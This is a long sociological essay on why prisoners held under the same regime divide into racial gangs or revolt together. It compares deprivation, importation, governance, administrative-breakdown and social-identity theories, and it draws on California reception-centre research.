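# Why prisoners held under the same regime divide into racial gangs or revolt together

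## Why the same confinement can divide prisoners or unite them

Among people confined in the same prison, under the same rules and guards, some have divided into racial groups that keep apart and police their own members, while others have rebelled or gone on strike together across racial lines. Sociologists began studying prisoner society around the middle of the twentieth century and have disagreed ever since about where its rules and loyalties come from.

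In California's prisons today, a newcomer has almost no choice but to join a group of his own race. In *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, the political scientist David Skarbek said that the shot-caller, the prisoner who gives orders in the yard for a gang or racial group, meets each new man or sends an associate. The newcomer learns the rules, who is in charge and how the groups are getting along. He may then exercise and spend time with the group and do jobs for it. By contrast, at Attica, a state prison in New York, men of several races took over D Yard in September 1971 and governed themselves together for four days.

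Confinement alone cannot explain both why prisoners at Attica revolted together and why prisoners in California's yards divide into racial gangs. Something else must differ between the two cases.

### Goffman's total institution

There is a good argument, starting from the sociologist Erving Goffman's work, that prison should wear away the differences between prisoners. *Extracts from Erving Goffman*, a set of passages from his book *Asylums* (1961) and other works, defines a "total institution" as a place where many people in a similar situation live and work together under one formal administration, cut off from the wider society for a long time. Prisons are his clearest example, but he also includes mental hospitals, barracks, ships and monasteries. Outside, people tend to sleep, work and play in different places, with different companions and under different authorities. In a total institution,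 a single authority runs all of this in one place. It moves people through the day in large batches, "all of whom are treated alike", on a timetable that officials set.

Admission removes much of what told people apart. In Goffman's account, as *Total institutions* (Jones and Fowles, 1984) explains it, staff may give the new arrival a number, take away his possessions, shave his head and issue him standard clothing. The role of inmate replaces the many roles he had outside. Almost nobody crosses the divide between inmates and staff. Each side holds a hostile stereotype of the other, and staff tend to see inmates as all the same: bitter, secretive and untrustworthy.

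One would expect these conditions to unite prisoners. They have lost the jobs, clothes and households that determined their status outside, they endure the same treatment every day, and the people responsible for it are a visibly separate group.

But prison removes only some of the signs that set men apart. A uniform hides what a man used to earn, but others can still see his skin colour and hear his accent, and once the other signs have gone, race may be the quickest thing for one stranger to recognise in another. Prisoners also put signs back. *Inmate Society in the Era of Mass Incarceration* (Kreager and Kruttschnitt, 2018), a review of research on prisoners' social life, mentions a study of Texas prisons in which men used their prison jobs to alter their uniforms to show their gang.

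Prisoners in the same position may still not act together. Jones and Fowles list four ways Goffman says inmates cope: they withdraw, fight the system, comply outwardly while they wait, or come to accept the institution's view of them. A prisoner can do all of these alone. Goffman's description of the regime explains why prisoners might share a grievance against staff, but not whether they will share anything else.

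### The convict code and the pains of imprisonment

Donald Clemmer, who published a study of an American prison in 1940, thought prisoners did share a culture, which newcomers learned. He called this learning "prisonization". The essay site LawTeacher, quoting at second hand, defines it as taking on, to a greater or lesser degree, the "folkways, mores, customs and general culture of the penitentiary".

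The convict code was at the centre of that culture. It was a set of unwritten norms that prisoners enforced individually before gangs took over. *I have to be a man for my son*, an article on fatherhood in prison, lists five themes that researchers have repeatedly found in the code. A prisoner should never inform on another, should distrust authority and keep away from staff, should be loyal to other prisoners, should be tough, and should "do his own time", or mind his own business. Skarbek describes a system in which everyone knew what good behaviour was and each man decided for himself whether to punish a breach, which he could do with gossip, a refusal to help, or violence.

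None of the code's five themes mentions race, and the only division it makes is between prisoners and staff. This gives prisoners a basis for unity, but a weak one, because a man who informs on nobody and minds his own business has kept the code without ever joining a protest. The criminologist Ben Crewe also defines the code as an idealised model of how a prisoner should behave, so evidence that prisoners recited it does not show that they followed it.

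The best-known explanation of why such a code arises comes from Gresham Sykes (2007), in *Society of Captives*, first published in 1958. Sykes studied New Jersey's maximum security prison, where about 300 staff governed roughly 1,200 men serving anything from a year to life. He argued that imprisonment deprives prisoners of liberty, goods and services, heterosexual relationships, autonomy and personal security. He called these deprivations the "pains of imprisonment" and understood prisoners' society as a response to them. Criminologists call this the deprivation account.

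Sykes saw solidarity as the response that eased the pains of imprisonment. If the men on a tier do not rob or betray each other, each has less to fear, and sharing goods makes shortages easier to bear. Nothing prisoners do restores their liberty, but a man who bears its loss with dignity and gives nothing away to the guards keeps some self-respect and sets an example. Prisoners called such men "real men" or "right guys". As Kreager and Kruttschnitt summarise the argument, these leaders refused to exploit other prisoners, provided things of use to the whole community, and so encouraged solidarity and passive resistance to the staff.

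Sykes knew that the same deprivations can also produce the opposite behaviour. The prison he studied also had "rats", who betrayed others for favours, "merchants", who sold scarce goods at other men's expense, and "gorillas", who simply took them. *Men, Merchants, and Toughs*, a study of how men react to imprisonment, emphasises exploitation rather than loyalty. Maximum security prisons force extremely frustrated men, already practised in breaking rules, to live close together, and these men appear to prey on one another a great deal. Every prisoner gains when the others keep the code, but a dishonest one gains more by robbing them while they keep it. Solidarity may therefore be the best response to the pains of imprisonment for prisoners as a group, even if no individual prisoner has reason to choose it.

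Mid-century solidarity among prisoners may not have been solidarity across race. California had one minority prisoner for every two white prisoners in 1951 and almost seven for every two by 2011, according to figures that Kreager and Kruttschnitt take from Skarbek. A code that held among a mostly white population had not been tested in the racial mix of a modern yard.

### Loyalties that prisoners bring with them

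John Irwin and Donald Cressey argued instead in 1962 that prisoners arrive with values and attachments already formed, and that prison culture comes largely from the street or the criminal trades. If this importation account is right, gangs inside should mirror the neighbourhood and racial gangs outside, a man's standing on the street should count in prison, and changes in crime and society should matter more than changes in prison conditions.

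American history after the 1960s seems to fit. *Inmate Subcultures*, a reference article, describes prisons in the mid-1970s becoming racially, politically and religiously divided, much like the country around them, until conflict among prisoners had replaced their old opposition to officers. *Indicators of social capital in prison*, a systematic review, provides evidence about individuals. It includes a study that followed prisoners over time and found that a stronger belief in the "code of the street" went with more violence inside, especially among men and women who were involved in gangs or lacked family support. This supports the claim that people bring norms into prison with them, but it is weaker evidence about groups, since a prisoner can be violent without belonging to one.

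Skarbek objects that California ran prisons for more than a hundred years without prison gangs, and that prisoners formed the first ones inside, in the late 1950s, to protect themselves. Similar communities have also sent men to prisons with quite different social orders, which should not happen if the men's origins determine which order develops.

If the pains of imprisonment are the same everywhere, the deprivation account cannot explain why prisoners unite in one place and split in another. Sykes's version partly avoids this problem, because he allowed that officials can ease the pains or make them worse, so the pains may differ between prisons. The importation account may also allow for both outcomes, since a prisoner may bring in either a gang loyalty or political beliefs that guide whom he sides with. Kreager and Kruttschnitt describe a third line of research, which they call situational,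 on how a particular regime and a particular population affect each other. This looks like the most promising way to explain the contrast between California and Attica, though saying that the outcome depends on the situation explains nothing without specifying which features of the situation matter.

### Gangs and the larger groups around them

A prison gang is a lasting organisation of prisoners that has leaders and exclusive membership and enforces its rules with violence. Writers often call any group of prisoners of one race a gang, which blurs an important distinction. The Mexican Mafia in California is a standard example of a prison gang. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, a paper that compares a formal model of enforcers with real cases, quotes the gang's constitution, which forbids a member to steal from another member or to raise a hand against him without sanction.

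Most prisoners who align with a gang do not belong to it. Skarbek says that the vast majority of those who align with Hispanics in Southern California's prisons are not members of the Mexican Mafia, and that the same is true of most of the traditional gangs. A small number of members direct a much larger racial group because the others believe their threats. Non-members follow the racial code, the informal rules for how prisoners behave towards their own and other racial groups, because ignoring it is dangerous.

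So a prisoner's outward conformity is a poor guide to what he feels. Kreager and Kruttschnitt report that former prisoners interviewed by the criminologist Rebecca Trammell described California's prisons as highly segregated, with violence commonly running along racial lines, yet most of them spent time every day with friends of other races. Prisoners can also group by race without strong gangs. At Solano, another California prison, Irwin later found that men still tended to sort themselves by race, but there was little tension and the boundaries were porous. He attributed this to close surveillance and the threat of transfer to a harsher prison, which had broken the gangs' authority. Irwin observed only one prison, and Trammell's interviewees were recalling prisons they had left, but both accounts suggest that racial company, racial hostility and gang control don't always occur together.

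### Four outcomes

"Divided" and "united" are too coarse for what prisoners do. Four outcomes need separate names.

Under a shared code, each prisoner answers for himself and nobody commands the rest. A factional order is a stable arrangement in which separate groups, usually racial, control their own members and deal with one another through leaders. In a coalition of factions, groups act together but keep their separate identities and leaders. Prisoners share a common prisoner identity when they see themselves first as prisoners facing the authorities and only second as members of a race or gang.

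| Outcome | Two men of different races fight | Prisoners confront the authorities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals under a shared code | The quarrel stays between the two men | Men join or stay out one by one |
| Factional order | Leaders settle it, or the two groups fight | Each group decides for itself |
| Coalition of factions | Leaders settle it to protect their agreement | Leaders commit their own men to a joint action |
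| Common prisoner identity | Prisoners of any race may step in | Men follow leaders of other races |

These are pure types, and a real prison may mix them or pass from one to another. The last two are the hardest to tell apart, because in both, men of every race are on the same side. How prisoners acted when nobody of their own race was giving the orders is better evidence than what their leaders announced, because leaders in a dispute with the authorities have a strong reason to claim that their followers are one people.

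Peace between prison gangs does not mean that prisoners have united. Shot-callers dislike large disturbances because they interrupt business, so a yard may be quiet because its gangs are keeping order. Kreager and Kruttschnitt report that the homicide rate in American state prisons approached 60 per 100,000 prisoners before 1980 and had fallen to 5 by 2000, and that riots also became rarer. Gangs were taking hold in the same period. Skarbek thinks officials also became much better at running prisons, and he says there are not enough data to determine how much each change contributed. Either change could have reduced killings without bringing prisoners together.

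Prisoners can riot at the same time without being united. In New Mexico in 1980, prisoners seized a prison and then used their freedom to take revenge on each other.

### Whether confinement is ever uniform

All of this assumes that the prisoners live under the same regime. Goffman's phrase about people "treated alike" describes a model of the total institution. Jones and Fowles stress that this model is an ideal type, a deliberately pure description to compare real institutions with, and that probably no real institution fits it exactly.

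American prisons do not treat all prisoners alike, and some of the differences bear directly on race and grouping. Officials score prisoners for risk, then house and treat the resulting groups differently. By one estimate that Kreager and Kruttschnitt cite, nearly a fifth of prisoners had spent time in solitary confinement in the previous year, about half of them for thirty days or more. Kreager and Kruttschnitt also describe California prisoners resisting orders to desegregate, and the authorities going along with prisoners' racial norms to keep the system stable. Because prisoners live in batches, staff choose each prisoner's companions, and if they chose by race, some of the division among prisoners began with those decisions.

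If staff house, search or punish two groups differently, the groups are not under the same confinement, even if they wear the same clothes and eat at the same hour. Their hostility may be a response to the difference in treatment. Equal treatment, even if equally bad, might reduce hostility between them. Anyone comparing a divided prison with a united one therefore has to find out how officials treated each group before attributing the result to the prisoners.

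## Theories of division and of revolt

Scholars study prison gangs mostly to learn how prisoners keep order, and riots to learn how it collapses. Few ask directly when prisoners will side with men of another race, so a reader has to infer the answer from their theories.

### How a need for order produces gangs

David Skarbek's governance theory is the most developed account of why prisoners divide. He thinks gangs exist chiefly to provide extralegal governance, meaning rules, protection and dispute settlement that prisoners supply because officials do not. *Covenants without the Sword?* (2016) gives several reasons why prisoners want it. They live among people who are unusually willing to rob or attack them. They share cramped quarters, where noise and poor hygiene bother neighbours and people quarrel over the telephone and the television. Many also want drugs, alcohol and other forbidden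 goods, but no officer will help a dealer collect a debt, and a Brazilian prisoner explained that if a buyer didn't pay, "I got no judge to complain to".

Reputation is the simplest remedy because nobody has to pay an enforcer or obey a leader. When a man fails to repay a loan, the lender can refuse to deal with him again, and so can other prisoners once they hear about it. People outside prison also rely on reputation. Skarbek (2024), in *The political economy of criminal governance*, cites a study of Shasta County, where rural neighbours knew one another's cattle and so knew whom to blame for trampled crops. They kept each other in line with gossip and ostracism, and settled who should pay for damage by their own norms instead of the law. California's convict code worked in much the same way while the prison population was small.

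As a prison's population grows, a cheat can more easily find somebody who hasn't heard about him. Being shunned by a few people also hurts him less when there are thousands of others to deal with, and each man can leave the punishing to someone else. Transfers make this worse because a man who is moved between prisons keeps arriving among strangers. Prisoners can't form a closed club of people they trust, as traders outside often do to solve this problem, because officials decide who comes in and nobody is free to leave.

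Size matters because the number of possible relationships grows much faster than the number of prisoners. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. As an illustration, take prisons of 700 and 5,200 men, which are close to the real averages of 710 prisoners in England and Wales in 2015 and 5,200 in California in 2006. The smaller prison has 244,650 pairs and the larger about 13.5 million. The larger prison therefore holds a little over seven times as many men but has 55 times as many relationships that could go wrong. If those 5,200 men sort themselves into four groups, and each group answers for its members, there are only six relationships between groups. A lender can then deal with a borrower he doesn't know personally, as long as he knows which group the borrower belongs to and whether that group makes its members pay.

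The count overstates the difficulty, since no prisoner deals with all the others, and officials may split a large prison into yards whose occupants rarely meet. It also leaves out the work of settling quarrels within groups, and four groups of 1,300 still contain about 3.4 million pairs of men who belong to the same group. Skarbek's claim that gang leaders know each member personally may be true of a gang with a few dozen members in one prison, but it can't be true of a racial group of 1,300. Groups of that size need middle ranks. The original constitution of Nuestra Familia, a gang that began in Northern California in the 1960s, provided for one general, up to ten captains, and lieutenants who directed the ordinary members. Prisoners also gather by home town or telephone area code, in sets they call "cars".

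### Answering for one another

In place of individual reputation, groups use what Skarbek calls a community responsibility system, in which the whole group answers for each member's debts and offences. If a man can't pay a dealer in another group, his own gang may pay the debt, make him work it off (perhaps by attacking somebody), or beat him until the creditor is satisfied. One former prisoner Trammell interviewed had handed over one of his own men to be beaten for a large drug debt. Otherwise, he said, "everyone fights which is bad for business and bad for us".

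A group that must answer for its members' mistakes will be careful about whom it admits. Gang leaders inspect a newcomer's official papers and drive out men convicted of sex offences, because nobody wants to answer for them. Membership has to be permanent and exclusive, because if a man belonged to two groups, or changed groups after borrowing, his creditor would be unsure which group to hold responsible.

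The system also works better if everybody belongs to some group. Skarbek quotes a prisoner who complained that Black prisoners were slow to instruct their newcomers, and who had to remind them that a new man had arrived on the yard. The complaint comes from one man's recollection, but Skarbek points out that groups that existed only to fight each other would hardly urge their rivals to recruit.

Skarbek does not assume that a useful institution will appear just because prisoners need it. In his account, leaders govern because they profit from it. When prisoners fight or riot, officials lock down entire cell blocks and every member of the racial groups involved, and a dealer who is locked in his cell can't trade. A dealer who stops a fight protects his income, and he also makes the yard quieter for men who never touch drugs. Owning a cell can provide a similar incentive. At San Pedro, a prison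 in Bolivia where prisoners buy and sell their own cells, running a housing section well raises the price of the cells in it.

In California, the incentive depends partly on how officials punish fights. They confine everyone of the same race as the men who fought, and so hold the racial group responsible too. If they locked up only the fighters, a shot-caller would lose less when two hot-tempered men from different groups attacked each other.

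Skarbek states the theory as five hypotheses, which in plain words are:

1. Prisoners provide their own governance when officials do not meet their demand for it.
2. They manage without gangs or central leaders where the population is small enough to learn reputations and punish cheats cheaply.
3. Ethnic diversity does not undermine that informal system in a small population, but it causes more trouble in a large one.
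4. Central bodies such as gangs arise only if some prisoners have the knowledge to run them and gain something by doing so.
5. Groups that answer for each member operate only where informal methods no longer work, and they find ways to mark who belongs, watch their members and let outsiders recognise them.

None of the five requires the groups to be racial. Race enters through the need for outsiders to recognise a stranger's group.

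### Why race marks the groups

Skarbek argues that racial segregation gives prisoners an easy way to tell who will answer for a man they don't know. To serve this purpose, a marker has to be visible at a distance, hard to fake and exclusive. Race comes close to meeting all these requirements in an American prison, since a uniform doesn't hide it. The obvious alternatives work less well, because a man can copy a tattoo or convert to a religion, and nobody can see which town he comes from.

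But the groups do not follow race exactly. Hispanic prisoners in California divide according to whether they come from the north, the south or the Fresno area. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Behavioral Economist's Case for Prison Gangs* quotes Skarbek and his co-author Garret Roth calling geography a secondary criterion. Some white gangs are rivals of each other. In these cases a stranger can't tell a man's group from his skin colour, so prisoners have to rely on questionnaires, paperwork and people who knew him outside. Since prisoners can identify each other's groups this way, the need for a marker is not enough to explain why they use race.

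Prisoners' own rules are better evidence of what racial separation is for. A white leader whom Trammell interviewed let his men play cards with Black prisoners and sell them methamphetamine, but not share a cell with them. "It's a lot about appearances," he said. This fits Skarbek's theory quite well, since trade between the groups brings in money, while sharing a cell would blur who belongs to which group. Racism could also explain the rule. In the American South before the civil rights movement, white people bought from and sold to Black people but refused to eat with them, and no one thinks they refused in order to keep track of debts.

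### Objections to governance theory

In a 2014 review of Skarbek's book *The Social Order of the Underworld*, the criminologist Tim Newburn found much of the argument convincing but thought it underplayed race. He considered race the central organising feature of American prison gangs. He also objected to the book's reliance on rational choice theory, which treats people as pursuing whatever ends they value and tends to neglect emotion. A prisoner may refuse to eat with men of another race because he fears or despises them, or because he wants to protect his group's standing, and the refusal looks the same to an observer in either case.

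Skarbek's best reply is that racial segregation among California's prisoners is more serious now than it was in the 1940s and 1950s. Racism was hardly weaker in America then, so racism alone can't explain the change. He attributes it to a new need to tell which group a stranger belongs to. The argument is good but not decisive, because the prisons were also mostly white in those decades, and white prisoners may have become more hostile once they were outnumbered.

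Skarbek writes in his history that Nuestra Familia first formed in response to violence and racial animosity from staff and other prisoners. But he leaves racism out of his hypotheses, which treat diversity as a source of disagreement and weaker cooperation. A theory may be right about why prisoners form groups even if something else, such as attitudes brought in from outside, is needed to explain which groups they form. Newburn regards governance theory as adding to the deprivation and importation accounts rather than replacing them, and this seems the most sensible way to use it.

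In a note to the 2016 article, Skarbek also takes the quality of official governance as given, though he accepts that outside politics and officials' dealings with prisoners may affect it. This lets him isolate how prisoners respond to it, but leaves out the part officers play in sorting men by race. One white prisoner told Trammell that officers had said he "would only run with the white guys".

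In his 2024 article, Skarbek puts more of the blame on the state. He describes gang rule as a consequence of government failure, and he criticises politicians who have little reason to reform prisons and a guards' union that spent decades lobbying for more prisons and longer sentences. He also co-wrote a formal model in which a warden keeps several gangs in existence to dilute their influence. The theory can therefore include officials who shape prisoners' groups, although its basic version leaves them out.

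Officials cannot meet every demand for governance by running a prison better. They could make prisoners safer and sell them more goods legally, as Skarbek recommends. But *Prison Gangs and Polycentric Governance Regimes*, a paper on how prisoners create order, lists assaults on sex offenders, former police officers and informants among the things prisoners want, and no decent administration will meet that demand.

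The theory may also be flexible enough to explain any result. Soviet labour camps sometimes held large populations, and officials did very little for prisoners' welfare, so one might expect powerful gangs. Skarbek says there were none because officials were oppressive rather than negligent and left prisoners no room to organise. That may be true of some camps, but it adds a condition that his first hypothesis doesn't contain. The example is also doubtful, because historians of the camps have described a fraternity of professional criminals, the *vory v zakone* or "thieves-in-law", who had their own code and courts.

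Skarbek's other test is more favourable to his theory. Gangs are powerful in the general population of the Los Angeles County jail but absent from its dormitories for gay and transgender prisoners. Each dormitory holds about a hundred people, many of whom know each other from earlier stays, and officials govern these units well because the units are politically sensitive. The theory predicts that gangs will not form under such conditions. But the case cannot show whether size, familiarity or good administration made the difference, or whether sharing a stigmatised identity also helped.

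Governance theory implies that gangs can both help and hinder a revolt. Every prisoner benefits from a concession whether or not he took any risk to win it, so few have reason to go first. A shot-caller can overcome this problem by ordering his men to take part. But he also loses money in a lockdown, and Roth and Skarbek say riots are less frequent where gangs exist, although it is as uncertain how much gangs contribute to this as how much they contributed to the fall in killings. If governance theory is right about these incentives, leaders should act together only when officials threaten something that is worth more to all of them than the trade they would lose. They would then form a coalition of factions that could still go to war with one another later.

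### Why deprivation is not enough for revolt

The simplest theory of revolt is that prisoners rebel when conditions become unbearable. Because hunger, overcrowding and brutality affect everyone in a prison, this theory seems to predict revolts that cross racial lines. But it does not explain why riots are rare even though bad conditions are common, or why some riots have broken out in prisons that were no worse than others nearby.

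One response is to measure deprivation against what prisoners expect. On this view, a promised improvement that never arrives is more likely to cause unrest than steady misery, because prisoners who had learned to live with their conditions now feel cheated. This helps explain when riots happen, but it is less useful for explaining who will join whom. Prisoners who feel cheated can blame the authorities, but they can also blame another race that seems to have got better jobs or a larger share of any improvements that did arrive.

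Sykes attributed the riots he studied in New Jersey to a change in how officials governed as well as to the pains of imprisonment. Officials had let influential prisoners run much of daily life in return for keeping the others calm. Treatment then became harsher, and officials also tried to take that power back, which undermined the men who had kept order.

### When the administration breaks down

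In *States of Siege* (1989), a study of American prison riots between 1971 and 1986, Bert Useem and Peter Kimball explained the riots mainly by how officials had run the prisons. They found that the administrations had been breaking down beforehand. Prisoners had escaped, rules were inconsistent, wardens were weak or changed often, guards were in open conflict with their superiors, and meals, work and recreation no longer followed a dependable routine.

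Breakdown of this kind makes a riot more likely in two ways. Guards who are demoralised or don't know who is in charge are less able to stop a small incident from spreading. The breakdown also changes how prisoners see their punishment. A man may accept confinement as lawful punishment for his crime but refuse to accept treatment that officials' own rules forbid. In this theory, deprivation makes a riot more likely when prisoners think it exceeds what the authorities have a right to impose.

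Goldstone and Useem (2012), in *Putting Values and Institutions Back into the Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, summarise the evidence as showing that the disorganisation of the state predicts prison riots and the organisation of inmates does not. If they are right, a riot can begin among prisoners who have no agreement with each other, and they may suddenly control a prison before anyone has decided whom they are fighting.

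Breakdown theory therefore predicts when prisoners will revolt better than it predicts whether they will do so together. Goldstone and Useem give an example from outside prison, the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which began after a court acquitted four officers accused of beating Rodney King. Organisational problems paralysed the police department. The crowds protested against the police, but they also used the authorities' loss of control to attack other ethnic groups, burning Korean-owned shops and beating a white truck driver.

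The way riots are studied weakens the evidence for breakdown theory. *Collective Violence In Prisons* (1999), a chapter on the psychology of prison riots, notes that researchers usually have to rely on official accounts, newspaper reports and government inquiries held after the event, because they can rarely watch a riot and it would be unethical to stage one. An inquiry into a riot is likely to find mismanagement because investigators look for it. Nobody holds a similar inquiry at a badly managed prison that hasn't had a riot, so it's hard to know how often the same failings don't lead to one.

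Useem and Goldstone's *Forging Social Order and Its Breakdown* compares a prison reform that failed in the 1990s with one that succeeded. New Mexico privatised several prisons, which soon had multiple riots. At Rikers Island in New York, which remained under public management, reforms ended many years of riots and violence. Useem and Goldstone conclude that administrators and governments can create the conditions in which order breaks down or returns. Two cases can't show which part of each reform mattered, or that private management caused the riots in New Mexico, but they do suggest that imprisonment doesn't inevitably lead to riots.

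### Riots as small revolutions

Jack Goldstone had studied revolutions before he worked on prisons. In *Prison riots as microrevolutions* (1999), he and Useem treat riots as small-scale revolutions, drawing on theories that start from the weakness of governments rather than popular anger.

In their 2012 article, they describe how the process works in a state. A government constantly needs money and staff, and its rulers, who are often the first to notice that it can no longer cope, attempt reforms. If the reforms threaten people who benefited from the old arrangements and also reveal how weak the government is, its opponents challenge it. Until then, most challengers prefer to keep their current position and wait for signs that the people in charge are vulnerable.

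In a prison, the administration corresponds to the government, and the guards correspond to the elites whose cooperation it needs. Suppose a new warden is ordered to change the regime but gets no extra money. Guards resent the changes and enforce them unevenly. Prisoners see the guards quarrel with the administration and conclude that the two may not act together in a crisis. This conflict resembles what Sykes saw in New Jersey, and it explains why well-intended reform can be dangerous.

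The comparison with revolutions also offers a way to explain alliances, which breakdown theory lacks. Goldstone and Useem note that scholars of revolution now give more weight to ideology because it can bring different classes into one coalition. The equivalent in prison would be an ideology that leads Black, white and Hispanic prisoners to believe they have the same grievance against the same opponent. A racist ideology, however, may make a prisoner just as willing to rebel while ruling out most of the allies he would need.

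But ideology and other conditions before a riot explain only part of its course. *Prison Riots*, a review essay, stresses that a riot also develops through what prisoners and authorities do to each other once it has started. A threat to storm the prison might push wary groups together, while an offer that officials make to one group might split them.

### Who counts as "us"

Social identity theory deals most directly with whom people treat as their own side. The psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed it in the 1970s to explain, among other things, when members of low-status groups accept their position and when they fight it. They began by observing that people think of themselves both as individuals and as members of groups, and that a person thinking as a group member will act for the group's benefit as well as his own.

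Whether people resist together depends first on permeability, which is how easily an individual can move from a low-status group to a better one. A prisoner who believes that good behaviour will earn him a privileged job has a reason to look after himself and avoid troublemakers. The most capable men are often the most likely to get these jobs, so permeability can also deprive a group of potential leaders. When prisoners cannot move up individually, each can improve his position only if the whole group's position improves.

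But people who are stuck together don't automatically rebel. If they think they deserve their low position, they have no complaint to unite around. If they think it is unfair but permanent, they may find other ways to keep their self-respect, such as comparing themselves with people who seem even lower. In prison this could encourage racial division. For example, a white prisoner who can't compete with the guards for status may console himself by looking down on Black prisoners.

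The theory predicts joint resistance when people cannot leave their group, think its position illegitimate and can imagine an alternative. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher develop this argument in *When Prisoners Take Over the Prison*, where they contend that a shared identity gives a low-status group the basis for effective leadership and organisation, and helps its members withstand stress and support each other. Part of their evidence comes from the BBC Prison Study, which was conducted in a staged prison. *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* reports that the prisoners overcame guards who had failed to identify with their role.

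This account is compatible with breakdown theory. When an administration breaks its own rules, prisoners have more reason to regard its power as illegitimate, and when it visibly loses control, they can more easily imagine another arrangement. Officials may at the same time close off prisoners' ways of improving their own position, by cancelling privileges or making parole unpredictable. A failing administration could therefore unintentionally create all the conditions for resistance.

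However, these conditions can apply to more than one group at once. A Black prisoner can't leave his race or the prison, and he may have good reason to think his position in each is unjust. The theory implies that he is likely to resist alongside his group, but not whether he will see that group as Black prisoners or as all prisoners.

In his later work on how people categorise themselves, Turner argued that people tend to see individuals as one group when the differences among them seem small compared with their differences from others. Equal mistreatment should therefore make the line between prisoners and staff stand out most, while racial lines should stand out if officials treat the races differently or if prisoners must rely on their race for protection. This need for protection connects social identity theory to governance theory, because a man who needs a racial group to guarantee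 his debts and his safety is reminded daily of which group he belongs to. It would take a strong common threat, or a dependable source of protection from outside his race, to make him think of himself first as a prisoner.

The theories differ enough for evidence from real prisons to count for some of them and against others.

| Theory | What would produce unity | Form the unity should take | What would count against the theory |
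| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | Leaders of every group expect to gain more from acting together than a lockdown would cost them. Alternatively, a small and well-run prison gives nobody a need for gangs. | A coalition of factions in the first case, individuals under a shared code in the second | Powerful racial gangs in small, well-run prisons, or men uniting against their leaders' orders |
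| Deprivation | Conditions worsen for everyone, or officials withhold an improvement that all prisoners expected. | A common prisoner identity | Severe shared hardship that leaves prisoners passive or sets races against each other |
| Breakdown of administration | Officials lose control, and prisoners of every race stop regarding their rule as legitimate. | The theory does not specify one | Riots in prisons with stable, consistent and legitimate management |
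| Riots as small revolutions | Officials lack resources and quarrel among themselves, while prisoners share beliefs that blame the authorities. | A coalition or a common identity, depending on the beliefs | Revolts against a strong and united administration, or lasting unity without shared beliefs |
| Social identity | Prisoners can't leave their group individually, think its position illegitimate, can imagine an alternative, and see staff as the main opposing group. | A common prisoner identity | Prisoners who meet all these conditions but still act by race |

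## How staff and prisoners sort each other by race

American sociologists who studied prisons in the 1950s largely ignored race. Those who studied them in the 1970s had to address it, because the civil rights movement had changed what Black prisoners expected and street gangs had entered the prisons. James Jacobs wrote about this period in *Stateville* (1977), a book on an Illinois penitentiary. Leo Carroll compared the routines and concerns of Black and white prisoners in a maximum security prison in *Hacks, Blacks, and Cons* (1974). He found some practical links between the two groups, but in everyday life he saw "a clear pattern of racial avoidance and segregation" (quoted in Goodman 2008, *It's Just Black, White, or Hispanic*).

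The white leader whom Rebecca Trammell interviewed in California decades later made much the same distinction between trading with Black prisoners and sharing a cell with them. Accounts like these explain which dealings across race prisoners accepted, but not how a new arrival was assigned to a racial group. Philip Goodman, then a doctoral student in criminology, watched officers and prisoners make that assignment several thousand times.

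### Arriving in California

Twelve of California's 33 prisons had a reception centre, where men from the county jails spent up to 60 days while staff decided where to send them. In 2005 Goodman spent about 60 hours at each of two men's centres, which he called Central and South. Each held about 6,000 men, roughly twice its design capacity. Officers thought Central, in a rural county north of Los Angeles, was well run. South, near the city, had about twice the average rate of reported assaults for a men's reception centre.

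Most men arriving at Central first heard a speech from an officer, who explained some of the rules and then offered "friendly advice", addressing them as "Whites, Brothers, Northerners, Southerners, Paisas". Northerners and Southerners are Hispanic prisoners from northern and southern California, and Paisas are mostly Mexican nationals. The officer warned them that the Bulldogs, a Hispanic gang from around Fresno, were attacking other prisoners, sometimes three or four against one. He said he wasn't giving them permission to retaliate, but they should "go talk to your peoples and see what's up". More than a hundred men usually heard this speech each day, though the officer left out the warning when the bus came from Fresno's jail.

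If the Bulldogs were attacking people, the men needed to know. But the officer was also telling men who had just got off the bus to ask their own racial or regional groups how to stay safe. Shot-callers gain much of their influence over newcomers by providing this kind of information.

Officers also had to fill out a housing form, number 1882, for every man. It had spaces for his ethnicity, his "gang/disruptive group" and his "group affiliation", with Skinhead, Crip and Blood printed as examples. Officers would accept only one race. When one man at Central listed Black, Native American, French and several others, the officers laughed at him, and the interviewer suggested that he was on psychiatric medication. County officers had already described this man as mentally ill, so the officers at Central may have been less patient with him than they would have been with others.

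A man at South gave a more ordinary answer, that he was Portuguese and usually lived with the "Others", but it wasn't accepted either. The officer told him that the choice was Black, White or Hispanic. When he repeated that he was Portuguese, a second officer suggested putting him with the Black prisoners, and he quickly agreed to go with the whites. The officer wrote only "White" on the form. Anyone who later counted South's white prisoners from its files would have included him without learning that he had objected.

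Staff later assessed each man's offence, history and needs, but inside the reception centre they kept using the racial category from his first day. Two men whose scores made them ideal cellmates would almost never share a cell if one was Black and the other white.

Some months before the study, Goodman toured Central and saw three small metal boxes on a dormitory wall, labeled "Black Barber", "White Barber" and "Hispanic Barber". A prisoner who wanted a haircut put a request in the box for his race, and a barber of that race cut his hair. A lieutenant explained that prisoners refused to use clippers that had touched the hair of someone of another race. Staff had accommodated the refusal he described, and they left the boxes where visitors could see them.

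### What a newcomer could bargain for

Goodman called the result of each interview a "negotiated settlement" between prisoners, officers and administrators. Administrators designed the form, which required every man to have a race. Officers decided which answers to accept. Prisoners had some influence because they arrived with very little paperwork, so officers relied on them to say what race they were, where they came from and whether they belonged to a gang.

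Some prisoners used this influence successfully. More than a dozen men who looked white to the officers said they were Southerners, and the officers accepted every one of them, though often with mockery or anger. A few white men at South persuaded officers to house them with the Crips, a gang that most people in prison thought of as Black. One officer explained that white prisoners would surely beat such a man up, but other Crips should be able to protect him. An older Hispanic man at Central said he no longer played "those games" and refused to be a Southerner. He and the officer settled on the Paisas, whom officers saw as less involved in violence.

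Officers did not grant other requests. More than a dozen men at Central said they ran with the Christians. Officers found this funny and never wrote it down, so these men could not ask to live together. A man who called himself Chicano was listed as Hispanic on his form. At South, officers told a Filipino prisoner they would record him as Asian but he had to pick another race to live with, and he chose Black prisoners.

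Officers gave way most readily to the groups they feared. Goodman suggests that they would rather record a combination that made little sense to them than risk angering a gang. A white man could live among Black prisoners because he was a Crip, but hardly ever because he had no objection to them. The Christians, whom one officer described as a "nonviolent prison gang", got no such consideration. Whatever the officers intended, this gave prisoners a reason to belong to a gang, and gangs benefited from seeming dangerous.

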